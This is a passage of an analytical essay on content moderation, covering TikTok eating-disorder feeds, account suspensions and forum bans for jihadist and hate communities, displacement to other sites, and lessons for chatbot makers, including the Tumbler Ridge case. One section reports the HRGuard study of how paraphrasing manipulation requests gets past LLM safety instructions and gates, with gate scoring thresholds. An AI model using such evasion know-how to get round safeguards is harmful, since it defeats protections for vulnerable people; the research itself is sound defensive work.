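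Other participants described a strong impulse to watch such videos when they appeared, even when they expected the videos to make them feel worse. Some had started with videos about recovery, and then the feed showed them material that encouraged the illness. One participant used TikTok less than Instagram because Instagram at least let her choose whom to follow.

These women had all seen or posted content about eating disorders, and the researchers recruited through eating disorder charities, so we can't tell from their accounts how common the experience is. They also couldn't see how the system worked, but their description fits records of what TikTok shows people. Griffiths and colleagues summarise earlier research in which users donated their TikTok data, covering more than a million videos. People with eating disorders were slightly more likely than others to engage actively with dieting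 videos, but TikTok was much more likely to show them such videos. The system seemed to respond more to how long they watched than to what they liked.

If so, a user can keep receiving the material without typing a tag, pressing a button or wanting more of it, and a search block doesn't prevent that.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, tested the feed more systematically for a late 2026 investigation called *The Looks Trap*. It set up six accounts posing as 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland. The researchers paused on and liked videos about appearance and fitness, scrolled for two hours, and collected 6,781 recommended posts, according to Faisal (2026) in the technology site Paktechstan.

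The Center's campaign page, *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, reports that one account received suicide or self-harm content within five minutes. By the second hour, a quarter of the recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules. When the researchers simulated worsening anxiety about their bodies, recommendations of suicide and self-harm content rose nineteenfold. Six accounts run by researchers looking for harmful content can't represent teenage boys in general, and the test wasn't about #SkinnyTok. But it does show that pausing on posts and liking them was enough to bring up harmful recommendations.

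Regulators have started to look at the feed as well. In June 2025 a French minister celebrated the blocking of one search term. In February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how its addictive design could harm users' wellbeing, and called for changes to the design. Amnesty International welcomed the finding in *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok's addictive harms* (2026).

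### Platforms with stronger and weaker moderation

*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024), which compares discussions of eating disorders on Twitter (now X), Reddit and TikTok, suggests that moderation as a whole can still help. Kristina Lerman, Minh Duc Chu and colleagues at the University of Southern California wrote the paper, and a journal published the final version in July 2025.

TikTok, Reddit and Twitter handled pro-anorexia content differently. TikTok blocked searches for well-known pro-anorexia terms and sent users to mental health resources. Reddit relied on volunteer moderators in each forum, although in 2018 the company itself closed forums that glorified anorexia. Twitter's rules prohibited glorifying self-harm, but in March 2023 a search for a term used by its pro-anorexia community still returned posts promoting food restriction.

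The researchers collected 2.6 million tweets from October 2022 to March 2023, about 15,000 TikTok videos and 178,000 Reddit submissions. They mapped which hashtags people used together and, on Twitter, who reposted whom. On Twitter, tags that glorified anorexia formed a dense cluster with tags for self-harm and suicide. The users who posted these tags mostly reposted one another, and the researchers describe them as an echo chamber. A separate group criticised the pro-anorexia users and stayed connected to other communities.

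On TikTok and Reddit, discussion leaned more towards recovery. Reddit's eating disorder forums had many links to forums on fitness, dieting and mental health. People found support on all the platforms. On Twitter and Reddit, people with eating disorders posted about sadness, fear and anger, and the replies were warmer than the posts. Lerman and colleagues conclude that platforms can restrict harmful content without destroying that support.

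Their TikTok data also included some tags that looked like deliberate misspellings, probably meant to get past moderation, but the videos under them discussed recovery. People trying to get well had apparently learned to evade the filter too, so a moderator can't treat a strange spelling as proof of bad intent. A recovery label doesn't prove that a post is safe either. Griffiths, Kannan and colleagues, in *Blurring the Boundaries*, found that TikTok posts labelled as recovery often contained features that reinforce eating disorders.

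The comparison has weaknesses that affect the claim about moderation. The researchers searched TikTok with the same keywords they used on Twitter. If TikTok had already removed or hidden the worst videos under those words, and users had moved on to other words, the search would have made TikTok look healthier than it was. On Reddit, the researchers mapped links between forums rather than people. They didn't collect the data needed to map who interacted with whom on TikTok, so they can't rule out an echo chamber there like the one they found on Twitter.

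The platforms also differ in their users, their design and the years the data cover. Elon Musk bought Twitter in the first month of the Twitter sample, and the company changed quickly after that. The researchers had no before-and-after comparison for any of the three platforms.

This finding is more consistent with the earlier ones than it may seem. Chancellor and colleagues showed that committed users stayed when tags were restricted, whereas Lerman and colleagues compared whole systems, in which search blocks worked alongside closed forums, volunteer moderators and the removal of posts. Twitter, which moderated least, had the most openly harmful community of the three platforms. Most likely, a hashtag ban slightly hinders newcomers and achieves little more unless the platform also acts on posts, groups and recommendations. Nobody has worked out how much of the difference each measure accounts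 for.

### Keyword filters and models that read meaning

A chatbot maker could copy a hashtag ban almost exactly. Software would compare each message with a list of forbidden words and return a fixed notice whenever one appeared. Like a hashtag ban, this filter would miss respelled words and harmful requests phrased in ordinary language, and it would show the notice to a nurse asking about anorexia.

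Unlike a block on hashtags or search terms, a language model can usually interpret a misspelled word from the rest of the sentence. It can also tell whether a user wants to hide an eating disorder from their parents or is a parent who suspects one, even when both use the same words. A classifier built on such a model can make the same distinction for a whole conversation. The evasion that Chancellor and colleagues counted, in which a community changes some letters of a word but keeps its meaning, is therefore much less of a problem for a chatbot than it was for Instagram in 2012.

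Platforms can use such models too. Griffiths and colleagues describe a system that combines images, on-screen text, sound and data on users' behaviour to find videos promoting an obsession with muscularity. These videos often get past keyword filters. Judging meaning rather than matching words is partly a matter of using newer technology.

Even when a system judges meaning, people can evade it by describing a request in words that hide its purpose. Rewording a request or presenting it as fiction still sometimes works, even against current models. Chatbot makers need to know how much detection worsens when the wording changes, and which safeguards are least affected.

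### Paraphrased requests for manipulation

*HRGuard* (2026), by Pei-Sze Tan, Tasuku Igarashi and Isao Echizen, measured this for manipulation in personal relationships, which is close to the methods of high-control groups. Its benchmark contains 1,000 conversations. In half of them, the user wants help manipulating someone, for example by isolating them from friends or gradually leading them to hand over money. In the other half, the user may be the victim and wants advice. Each conversation has five user messages, which start with the situation and move towards a concrete plan.

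The researchers wrote 500 conversations in direct language, then paraphrased each one to make its purpose less explicit. They gave the conversations to eight models, mostly small or open-weight ones, and tried three safeguards. The simplest was a general system instruction to behave safely. The other two were gates, which are classifiers that can stop the exchange. One gate checks everything the user has written so far and can block the model from answering. The other checks the model's reply in the context of the conversation and replaces it with a refusal if it is harmful.

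Both gates keep a running score. A separate model checks each turn for warning signs, which are weighted: an attempt to isolate someone scores 3, for example, and grooming them for money scores 5. The gate adds the current turn's score to 85 per cent of the previous total, and intervenes if one turn reaches 5 or the total reaches 6. If three turns in a row each score 3, the total goes from 3 to 5.55 and then to about 7.7, so the gate stops the conversation on the third turn, although no single turn would have triggered it. Some signs, including grooming for money, trigger it at once.

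Tan and colleagues report the direct and paraphrased conversations separately for four of the models. The figures below show the percentage of would-be manipulators who received harmful help, first in the direct version and then in the paraphrased one.

| Model | No safeguard | Safety instruction | Gate on the user's messages | Gate on the model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.2 / 72.4 | 45.2 / 62.0 | 0.0 / 8.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
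| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4 / 71.2 | 76.8 / 71.6 | 0.0 / 11.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 74.4 / 83.2 | 12.8 / 31.2 | 0.0 / 5.2 | 0.8 / 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 87.6 / 88.8 | 9.6 / 37.2 | 0.0 / 6.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Without a safeguard, the models helped at least about three-quarters of the manipulators, and paraphrasing made no consistent difference, presumably because so little was blocking harmful requests already. The safety instruction worked well on the two DeepSeek models when users asked directly, but with indirect wording, harmful help more than doubled on one and nearly quadrupled on the other. The gate on users' messages caught every direct request but missed 5 to 12 per cent of paraphrased ones. Paraphrasing barely affected the gate on replies.

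That last result makes sense, because a manipulator who describes a plan to extract money as a delicate conversation between friends still needs the reply to contain the plan. However vague the request was, a schedule of messages designed to wear down a lonely person is recognisable in the reply, which gives chatbot makers a place to check that platforms don't have.

The near-zero figures overstate the gate's effect, however. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, decided which replies the gate should remove and then judged whether the remaining conversation was harmful, so the gate had already removed most of what that model would score as harmful. Harm also fell sharply when two other models re-scored the full set of conversations. It rose under a third, apparently because that model often counted refusals as harmful. Those three judges' estimates of how often unprotected models gave harmful help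 ranged from 9 to 50 per cent, so the evidence that gates reduce harm is much stronger than the evidence on how common it is without them.

The gates weren't reliable with every model either. Across all eight models, the gate on replies did nothing for one and the gate on messages did almost nothing for another, until the researchers combined each gate with a second safeguard. The running score also mattered less than its design suggests. Versions that looked only at the current turn intervened about as often, and most interventions came in the first two turns. The benefit seems to have come mostly from asking a model specific questions about manipulation. Three general-purpose safety classifiers, which don't use those questions, left far more harmful help in place.

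The paraphrases also test the gates less than a determined person would. The researchers rewrote each conversation once, in advance, and nobody reworded a message after a refusal. They also marked which users were victims so that the gates wouldn't stop them. A real chatbot doesn't have that information, and without it the gates wrongly stopped some of the people asking for protection.

### Rewording without a community

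A user who gets past a chatbot's safeguards by rewording a request receives a reply but is not put in contact with other users. On Instagram, a respelled tag is useful only if other people learn it, and once they do, it leads them to one another as well as to posts. They can like, comment, compare themselves and notice who belongs. Chancellor and colleagues measured those interactions when they found more engagement among the variants.

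The fear that a ban will push people into a smaller and more extreme community has no direct equivalent in a private chat, because tightening a chatbot's rules doesn't create a new meeting place. People can still use forums and social media to share phrasings that get past the rules, much as users pass round a new tag. But one change to the model can stop a phrasing from working, whereas Instagram had to find each new spelling among millions of posts.

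Without hashtags, chatbot makers also lose the scrutiny of outsiders. Because #SkinnyTok was public, journalists, charities and a French minister could all see it, argue about it and put pressure on TikTok. If thousands of people separately ask a chatbot to help them eat less than is safe, no tag connects their conversations and no outsider can count them. Only the maker could notice the pattern, and it would have to look for what people mean, since they won't all use the same words.

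The lesson from the feed may apply to chatbots better than the one from tags. TikTok blocked searches for certain videos, but its feed kept recommending them to people who hadn't asked for them. Some chatbots remember earlier conversations, and some suggest what to ask next. If a user once asked about losing weight and the chatbot kept returning to the subject, a filter on the user's messages would not catch it. Makers would have to check what the chatbot brings up unprompted as well as its answers.

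## Suspending accounts and closing groups

A hashtag ban makes posts harder to find but doesn't remove the people who write them. Platforms go further when they suspend an account or close a group. Suspended users lose their connections to other people, which are harder to replace than the account itself. The usual objection, that these measures are futile because anyone can open a new account in minutes, overlooks that an account on a social network is of little use without those connections.

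### What a suspended user loses

Much of the early research was on Twitter, where a user's posts mainly reached their followers. When Twitter suspended an account, the user lost all their followers and usually all their posts. They could come back under another name, but they had to find their old contacts, some of whom Twitter had also suspended, and persuade them to follow the new account. This took time that they might have spent recruiting.

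Suspensions also affect newcomers who are curious about a movement, since they are likely to come across its busiest accounts first. If those accounts keep disappearing, newcomers have less to read and fewer people to talk to, and may lose interest.

In 2015 an Islamic State supporter circulated advice on coming back after a suspension, explaining that opening a new account was the easy part and that users should concentrate on getting their followers back.

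### Islamic State supporters on Twitter

That advice comes from Berger and Perez's *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* (2016), which tracked English-speaking supporters from June to October 2015. One supporter kept a list of accounts so that others could find each other, and the researchers checked it almost every day for a month from 21 August. The list usually held more than 1,000 accounts, though some belonged to people who didn't support Islamic State. Berger and Perez left out accounts with more than 9,500 followers because none of those openly supported the group.

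From late August, about 1.8 per cent of the listed accounts disappeared each day, nearly all because Twitter had suspended them. At that rate, if every account were equally at risk, about 40 per cent would have gone within four weeks. Supporters replaced the lost accounts, and the network neither grew nor collapsed. The average account's follower count ranged from 327 to 480 over the whole period and settled at around 350. Berger and Perez think suspensions explain most of this stagnation, because a group of active Twitter users would normally grow.

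Berger and Perez then looked closely at four people who kept coming back under the same display name. These four had opened more accounts than anyone else on the list, so they were both the most often suspended and the most persistent. All four lost followers over the period, even though each ran several accounts at once for part of it. Two returned and stayed online for several days without another suspension, but had far fewer followers than before. Berger and Perez suggest that the users or their followers had become discouraged, or that the users were posting more cautiously to avoid another suspension.

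The sample is only four people and leaves out anyone who gave up after a first suspension, so we can't use it to estimate how many people Twitter drove away for good. The study also has no comparison group of similar supporters whom Twitter left alone. Activity might have fallen anyway, because some prominent members of the network died in Syria during these years and Islamic State was becoming more worried about what its people revealed online. The study is more convincing about the effect on individuals, because people who lose an account lose its followers too, and these four had strong reasons to win theirs back.

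Suspended Islamic State supporters also became easier to find when they tried to regroup. By early 2016, the group's opponents were searching for the phrase that returning supporters used to announce themselves, and reporting the accounts they found.

### How Twitter treated other jihadists

Twitter became much more aggressive over the next two years. By its own count, it suspended 1.2 million accounts for promoting terrorism between August 2015 and the end of 2017. Conway and colleagues measured the results in *Disrupting Daesh* (2019), a revised version of a 2017 report for the research network VOX-Pol. Daesh is another name for Islamic State.

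The researchers found 722 accounts that supported Islamic State and 451 that supported other jihadist groups, such as the Taliban and al-Shabaab, all active between February and early April 2017. Twitter suspended more than a quarter of the Islamic State accounts within five days of their creation, and about 65 per cent within 70 days. It suspended less than 1 per cent of the other jihadist accounts within five days, and less than 20 per cent within 70 days. The real gap was probably wider, because Twitter often removed Islamic State accounts within minutes, before the researchers could record them.

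The median Islamic State account had 14 followers, compared with 177 for similar accounts in 2014. The other jihadists' accounts had about 13 times as many. (These are medians, so they can't be set beside Berger and Perez's averages. For 2014, Macdonald, Grinnell and colleagues (2019), in *Daesh, Twitter and the Social Media Ecosystem*, cite an average of 1,004 followers, which a few very popular accounts must have pulled up.)

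Both sets of accounts were on Twitter in the same months, so a general change in how people used the platform can't explain the difference between them. But Islamic State's loss of territory, and perhaps of some of its appeal, might explain it, as might the choice of the other jihadist accounts, which the researchers gathered only for comparison, without trying to make them representative. An account that lasts three days has little time to attract followers, whatever its owner believes. The comparison is therefore good evidence that suspension kept accounts small, but we can learn little from it about whether the people behind them lost interest.

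The unequal treatment is troubling in itself. Other groups that also justified violence could keep functioning communities on Twitter, possibly because officials focused so heavily on Islamic State. Conway and colleagues criticise researchers and counterterrorism professionals for the same narrow focus.

Even against Islamic State, suspending accounts disrupted the community more than the propaganda. On 3 April 2017 the researchers found 153 accounts, all but ten run by supporters, that had posted links to that day's official material. About 50 were new accounts with no followers, created that evening to post the links. All 153 were still up at seven the next morning, but only 35 per cent survived until midnight. By then supporters had opened a similar number of accounts to spread the next day's links.

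Accounts like these probably reached few people. Macdonald and colleagues report earlier findings that Twitter often suspended them within a day of their creation, and that other users seldom shared their posts. Supporters had also stopped using the flags and names that once helped them recognise each other, because these attracted moderators. Most of the community's social life had moved to the messaging service Telegram.

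### Two hateful forums on Reddit

Reddit is divided into forums by subject, so the company can close a forum and leave its members' accounts open. In 2015 it closed a forum with more than 150,000 subscribers that ridiculed fat people, and a racist one with more than 20,000. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) followed the people who had posted in either forum at least five times. It matched each of them with a user of similar forums whose account was similar in age, activity and ratings from other users.

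| Group | Users | Stopped posting on Reddit | Deleted their account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum ridiculing fat people | 22,211 | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| Matched users | 22,211 | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| Racist forum | 3,347 | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Matched users | 3,347 | 15.7% | 13.4% |

Members left at a higher rate than the matched users, but most stayed. To measure how those who stayed changed, the researchers listed words distinctive of the closed forums and checked by hand which ones people mostly used to express hatred. They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among the matched users from the change among the members, so that a trend affecting all of Reddit cancels out. The gap in hateful words between members and matched users shrank by 91 per cent for the first forum and 81 per cent for the second. With a longer, unchecked list, the figures were 82 and 59 per cent.

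Many members moved to other forums on Reddit. The researchers found no significant rise in hateful language there, either from the newcomers or from existing users. Members also set up replacement forums, but Reddit closed some before they could grow and the rest died out within weeks.

These results are better evidence of cause than a before-and-after count, but the most hateful members may have been the ones who left, and the analysis assumes that the people who stayed would have stayed anyway. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) also points out that the earlier study counted what members had written inside the forums before Reddit closed them. Closing the forums would therefore have produced some of the drop even if nobody behaved differently anywhere else.

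Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoid this by leaving those posts out. They studied June 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 forums at once, and identified about 189,000 people who had commented in the larger ones. In the forums that stayed open, these people used about 20 per cent fewer slurs after the closure. The fall remained when the researchers compared them with other people in the same discussions, so moving to politer forums doesn't fully explain it. The most active members also commented about 10 per cent more on the rest of Reddit.

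The two studies cover different forums and count different words, but the 20 per cent figure is probably the better guide to how much closing a forum changes its members' behaviour. A moderator who mainly wants less hatred on the site would also count the hateful posts that the closed forums would have gone on producing.

### Audiences of hate organisations on Facebook

*Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023), by two researchers at Meta, studied the audiences of hate organisations on Facebook. On six occasions, Facebook had removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once, leaving nobody to help the others regroup. The study sampled 26,359 people who had seen or interacted with those members' posts in the month before the removal.

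The six removals happened at different times, so Thomas and Wahedi could compare an audience that had just lost its organisation with audiences that hadn't yet lost theirs. This comparison works if the timing was unrelated to the audiences' behaviour. They argue that it was, because Facebook acted whenever its investigators had gathered enough evidence. The audiences had also been following similar trends before the first removal.

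People saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day before a removal and nearly 0.5 fewer afterwards. They saw less even when the researchers ignored posts by the removed members, so they weren't finding the same material elsewhere on Facebook. But the quarter of the audience who had seen most of the organisation's posts at first saw and wrote more hateful content, and interacted more with each other, before falling below their earlier level within two months.

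Of the four main studies here, this one has the best design for showing cause. But it covers only six removals, it relies on software to identify hateful content, and its longest follow-up was 73 days. The protests after the killing of George Floyd also caused a spike in hateful content during the study. Outsiders would need Meta's data to repeat the study.

*Subdued but Unbroken* (Zhong and Zhang, 2025) found that Twitter's removal of the Proud Boys, an American far-right group, in August 2018 had little effect on how well the group's supporters held together. The study analysed 12 million tweets by about 9,000 supporters from the year before and the year after the removal, looking at how much they posted, whether they shared each other's messages and how strongly they identified with the group.

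The two findings are compatible because many people in the Facebook audiences barely knew the organisation, whereas the Proud Boys' supporters were already attached to theirs. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (2025) notes that researchers haven't agreed on whether removing people from platforms works. They may disagree partly because they measure its effect on different people. Removing an organisation seems to help people at its edges, who might otherwise have been drawn in, much more than it changes its committed supporters.

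### Banning a chatbot user

A chatbot user has no followers to lose in a ban, but may lose saved conversations, any information the chatbot had stored about them and perhaps a paid subscription. Berger and Perez's four users could open new accounts quickly but still not recover what they had lost. A chatbot user who manages to register again recovers nearly everything, because the new account gives them the same model, which will answer as well on the first day as it did before the ban.

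Chatbots therefore lack the main mechanism that made suspension effective on Twitter. A chatbot ban has to work by keeping the person out, which suspension did badly on Twitter. To do this, the company has to recognise someone who is trying not to be recognised. Stricter identity checks would help, but every other user would lose some privacy too, including people who ask a chatbot about things they can't discuss at home.

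There is no audience to protect either, except on companion services that let users publish characters. If a company bans someone who published a character that encourages self-harm, and also removes the character, other users lose contact with it, so the platform evidence applies fairly directly.

Reddit's approach may be more useful to chatbot makers than Twitter's. Reddit closed groups where people behaved badly but let the members stay on the site, and many behaved somewhat better in the remaining groups. A chatbot maker does something similar when it changes how the model responds, because the change applies to every account, including a new one opened by a banned user.

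A ban can still be worthwhile, because it interrupts someone who is getting help with something dangerous, and some people won't bother to return. But the company can then no longer see what that person is doing. It may do better to keep the conversation open and offer support when someone is in distress. If someone seems to be planning violence, the company has to decide whether to tell anybody.

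### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old whom OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT eight months earlier killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at the local secondary school, injured many others, and killed herself.

OpenAI described what happened in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CP24 on 26 February. An automated system flagged her account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer her. Ann O'Leary, a vice-president, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". The Wall Street Journal had reported that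 the posts included scenarios of gun violence and had alarmed staff.

The shooter then opened a second account. OpenAI has systems meant to stop banned users from returning, but O'Leary wrote that she had somehow evaded them. The company discovered the second account only after the police released her name, and then passed it on to the police.

OpenAI promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban, to set up a direct contact with Canadian police and to change its rules for referrals. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the June 2025 account under the new rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

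The published wording doesn't make clear what changed. The old test was "credible and imminent planning", and the new one is an "imminent and credible risk". An attack eight months away isn't imminent in the ordinary sense, so if the June account would now qualify, OpenAI must be reading "imminent" more loosely or giving more weight to other signs, and outsiders can't check which.

Bond (2026) reports for the American broadcaster NPR, in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that families of seven victims sued in April. They accuse OpenAI and Altman of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the attack. Thirty more people who had been at the school, including pupils and teachers, sued on 2 September.

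The September complaints go further, alleging that OpenAI's investigators judged the shooter a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations and policy team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision, and said public relations had played no part.

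David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI was to blame for the new lawsuits because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*.

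OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September to dismiss the victims' lawsuits, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). It repeated its arguments on 7 December, days after a judge refused to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations entirely sealed. According to *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that the plaintiffs have quoted the chats selectively.

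Those numbers count in OpenAI's favour, but they don't cover what ChatGPT wrote when it didn't refuse. If many of the refusals came on the second account, ChatGPT was repeatedly refusing requests from someone OpenAI had already banned, and nobody noticed who she was.

The case shows that a banned user can return undetected and that a ban can leave a company knowing less about someone dangerous, but not how often either happens. The public knows about this ban because of the attack, whereas a ban that permanently deters someone never makes the news. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many people OpenAI bans over violent conversations, how many return and how many go on to hurt anyone. It is also uncertain whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack, as British Columbia alleges.

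### Whether to tell the police

The best reason to report a flagged user is that a chatbot company sees only some of what that person does. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had also made an online game that simulated a massacre in a shopping mall. Police who knew about both the game and the chats might have looked more closely, though neither proves that somebody is about to kill. Other users can't see a private chat, so if the company bans the person without reporting them, the warning reaches nobody else.

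Eby says companies can't be trusted to choose their own threshold for reporting and wants a national minimum. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them. His concern would be fair even if every allegation about Lehane were false.

OpenAI argues that it doesn't legally have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The argument has some merit. A therapist has met the patient, is trained to judge threats and can ask another question before deciding whether to warn anyone, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only a transcript from a stranger. The chatbot could ask the question, but OpenAI would then be using it to gather evidence against the user, which few people would expect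 from a product they confide in.

Privacy matters for safety as well as for its own sake. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before they tell anyone else, and might not if they expected a visit from the police. The accounts of this case give no evidence of how many people would stay silent, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this risk. Reviewers will also sometimes report novelists and people who are merely angry. A report can do damage even when the worry is reasonable. Armed officers may frighten or injure someone who is mentally ill, and in a country that persecutes a religious minority, a company that reports "extremism" could send a harmless believer to prison.

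These objections are strong against broad reporting but weaker against a narrow rule. A company could refer users who threaten others and show signs of real preparation, even if an attack isn't imminent, after a trained person has read the conversation. Not requiring imminence would lead to more mistaken reports, so outsiders would need to see how many referrals a company makes and how many were justified. An outside standard could require companies to disclose those figures, and would also stop them from competing to promise the most privacy to people they have reason to fear.

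Such a rule would rarely apply to people in self-harm communities or cults. A teenager in a self-harm community is mainly a danger to herself, and a man who has begun to doubt his guru usually isn't a danger to anyone. Reporting either of them to the police because a classifier flagged the conversation could take away one of the few places where they felt able to talk.

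## Where banned users go

Most studies of suspensions measure what happens on the platform that imposed them. Twitter or Reddit may become calmer after a ban only because the banned community has moved elsewhere, which researchers call displacement. Communities usually shrink when they move, although critics of bans sometimes assume they stay intact. A smaller community can still do a lot of harm, so researchers have to work out how much of the harm moved.

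### A simple model of displacement

A displacement study has to measure how many people move, how active and extreme they become, and how many newcomers the new site attracts. The first two can go into a simple model. Suppose a platform bans a community, a share m of its members move to another site, and the rest stop. If each person who moves then does r times as much harm as before, the community's total harm is m × r times its old level. The ban reduces harm if m × r is below 1.

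If a fifth of the members move and each becomes three times as harmful, total harm falls by 40 per cent, to 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 of its level before the ban. Each member who moved would have to become more than five times as harmful for the ban to increase total harm.

In the model, every member does the same amount of harm before the move. In practice, the people who move are often the most active. If the fifth who moved had already been doing three times as much harm as the average member, and carried on as before, total harm would also fall by 40 per cent, even though the move hadn't made anyone worse. Researchers can separate these two explanations only by following the same people from one site to the other.

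The model also omits newcomers, as well as members who stay on the old platform and behave the same way in another part of it. Harm doesn't necessarily add up person by person, since fifty people who encourage one another to kill may be more dangerous than a thousand who trade insults. Researchers can't observe most of the harm, so they count posts, users and words that software rates as toxic, and hope that these counts rise and fall with the harm.

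### Jihadist channels on Telegram

Conway and Lakhani's *Islamic State's Twitter network is decimated* pointed out that many of the Islamic State supporters Twitter suspended moved to Telegram, where fewer people would come across them but the community might be more committed. Europol, the European Union's police agency, then tried to disrupt jihadist networks on Telegram too, in coordinated operations in October 2018 and November 2019. *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, compares the two operations using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups.

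The 2018 operation had only a modest effect on Telegram, though supporters shared more links to other platforms afterwards. After the 2019 operation, jihadists' posts, forwarded posts and links fell sharply and were still low when the study ended.

Supporters tried harder to recover the second time, creating 105 new channels, up from 12 after the first operation. But the 2019 channels lasted an average of 14 days, compared with 302 for the 2018 ones. The later channels also posted far more each day (56.8 posts against 4.6), perhaps because the people running them expected to lose them soon. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 800 posts over the life of a 2019 channel and 1,400 over the life of a 2018 one. Propaganda still got out, but followers had to find a new channel about every two weeks.

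CREST credits the 2019 result to sustained pressure combined with police work by national authorities. That is plausible, but Islamic State also lost its last territory in Syria in March 2019 and its leader that October, and either loss could have discouraged supporters. The data come from Telegram, so they are better evidence of supporters' losses there than of any gains on the several other services they tried, including Twitter and small messaging apps.

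Islamic State tried to move to one of those apps, TamTam, and failed, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown*. The institute also followed a neo-Nazi group with more than 13,000 Telegram subscribers that began moving to another platform before any crackdown reached it. When the institute wrote, the group had nearly 1,000 subscribers on the new platform, less than 8 per cent of its Telegram following. This was an early count, and some of those subscribers may have used both platforms.

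### Two Reddit communities that built their own sites

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two communities that left Reddit for their own websites. The_Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Its moderators had already built and advertised a backup site when Reddit stopped most of the forum's members from posting in February 2020. Incels was a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, many of them hostile to women. Reddit banned it in November 2017, and a former core member set up a replacement.

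The researchers collected more than six million posts from the four months before and after each move. They fitted one trend line to daily activity before the move and another to daily activity after it, leaving out 15 days on each side. They then measured the gap between the lines at the date of the move. The table shows that gap as a percentage of average daily activity before the move.

| Daily measure | The_Donald | Incels |
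|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | −30% | −150% |
| Active users | −65% | −116% |
| Posts | −55% | −73% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |

(A fall of more than 100 per cent is possible because Incels had been growing quickly. By the time of the ban its activity was well above the four-month average, so it could drop by more than that average.)

The study's raw totals are less encouraging for Reddit than these figures. About 18,100 people wrote 358,000 posts in the Incels forum in the four months before the ban. In the four months afterwards, about 2,300 people wrote 411,000 posts on the new site. In the model's terms, m was about 0.13 and r about 9, so the community produced about 1.15 times as many posts (m × r) as before. For The_Donald, users fell by about half and posts by only 10 per cent.

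Both calculations are correct, but they use different baselines. The trend lines compare activity after the move with the level the community had reached by then, and they show a large drop for Incels. The totals measure how much the community produced, and the new Incels site soon grew from its lower starting point. The_Donald's posting also rose again over the four months, but much of the rise coincided with the protests after George Floyd was killed in May 2020. When the researchers left out the weeks after his death, the upward trend disappeared.

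The new sites were busy mostly because the most active users had moved there, so an r of 9 doesn't mean that the ban made people nine times as active. The researchers found 286 people who used the same name on both Incels sites, and 8,651 who did so for The_Donald. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, where the Incels group averaged 320 posts each, compared with 20 for the whole forum. After moving, they typically posted less, by about 31 per cent for Incels and 43 per cent for The_Donald.

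The most active quarter of these users cut their posting to about 25% of its earlier level, while the least active quarter at least doubled theirs. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the move hadn't energized a core of committed users. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who post unusually often in one period tend to post less in the next, with or without a ban.

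The tone of The_Donald got worse. Among posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats or leftists, the share that software rated as highly toxic rose by 42 per cent. Individual users also became more toxic, so the change wasn't only due to which users had moved. Incels showed no significant rise. The number of posts on The_Donald fell by 55 per cent. Even if all of its posts had become 42 per cent more likely to be toxic at the same time, the number of toxic posts would have fallen by about 36 per cent, though that reduction would have shrunk as posting recovered.

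The researchers say they can't tell whether society is better off with fewer but more toxic posts. They advise acting early, since a smaller community has fewer members to take with it when it moves.

### QAnon followers on Voat

QAnon is a conspiracy theory about a cabal of powerful child abusers, and some of its believers have committed violence. Reddit closed its largest QAnon forum, GreatAwakening, in September 2018. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compared GreatAwakening's members with those of a forum that ridiculed fat people, which Reddit had closed in 2015. Both communities regrouped on Voat, a near copy of Reddit with no moderation.

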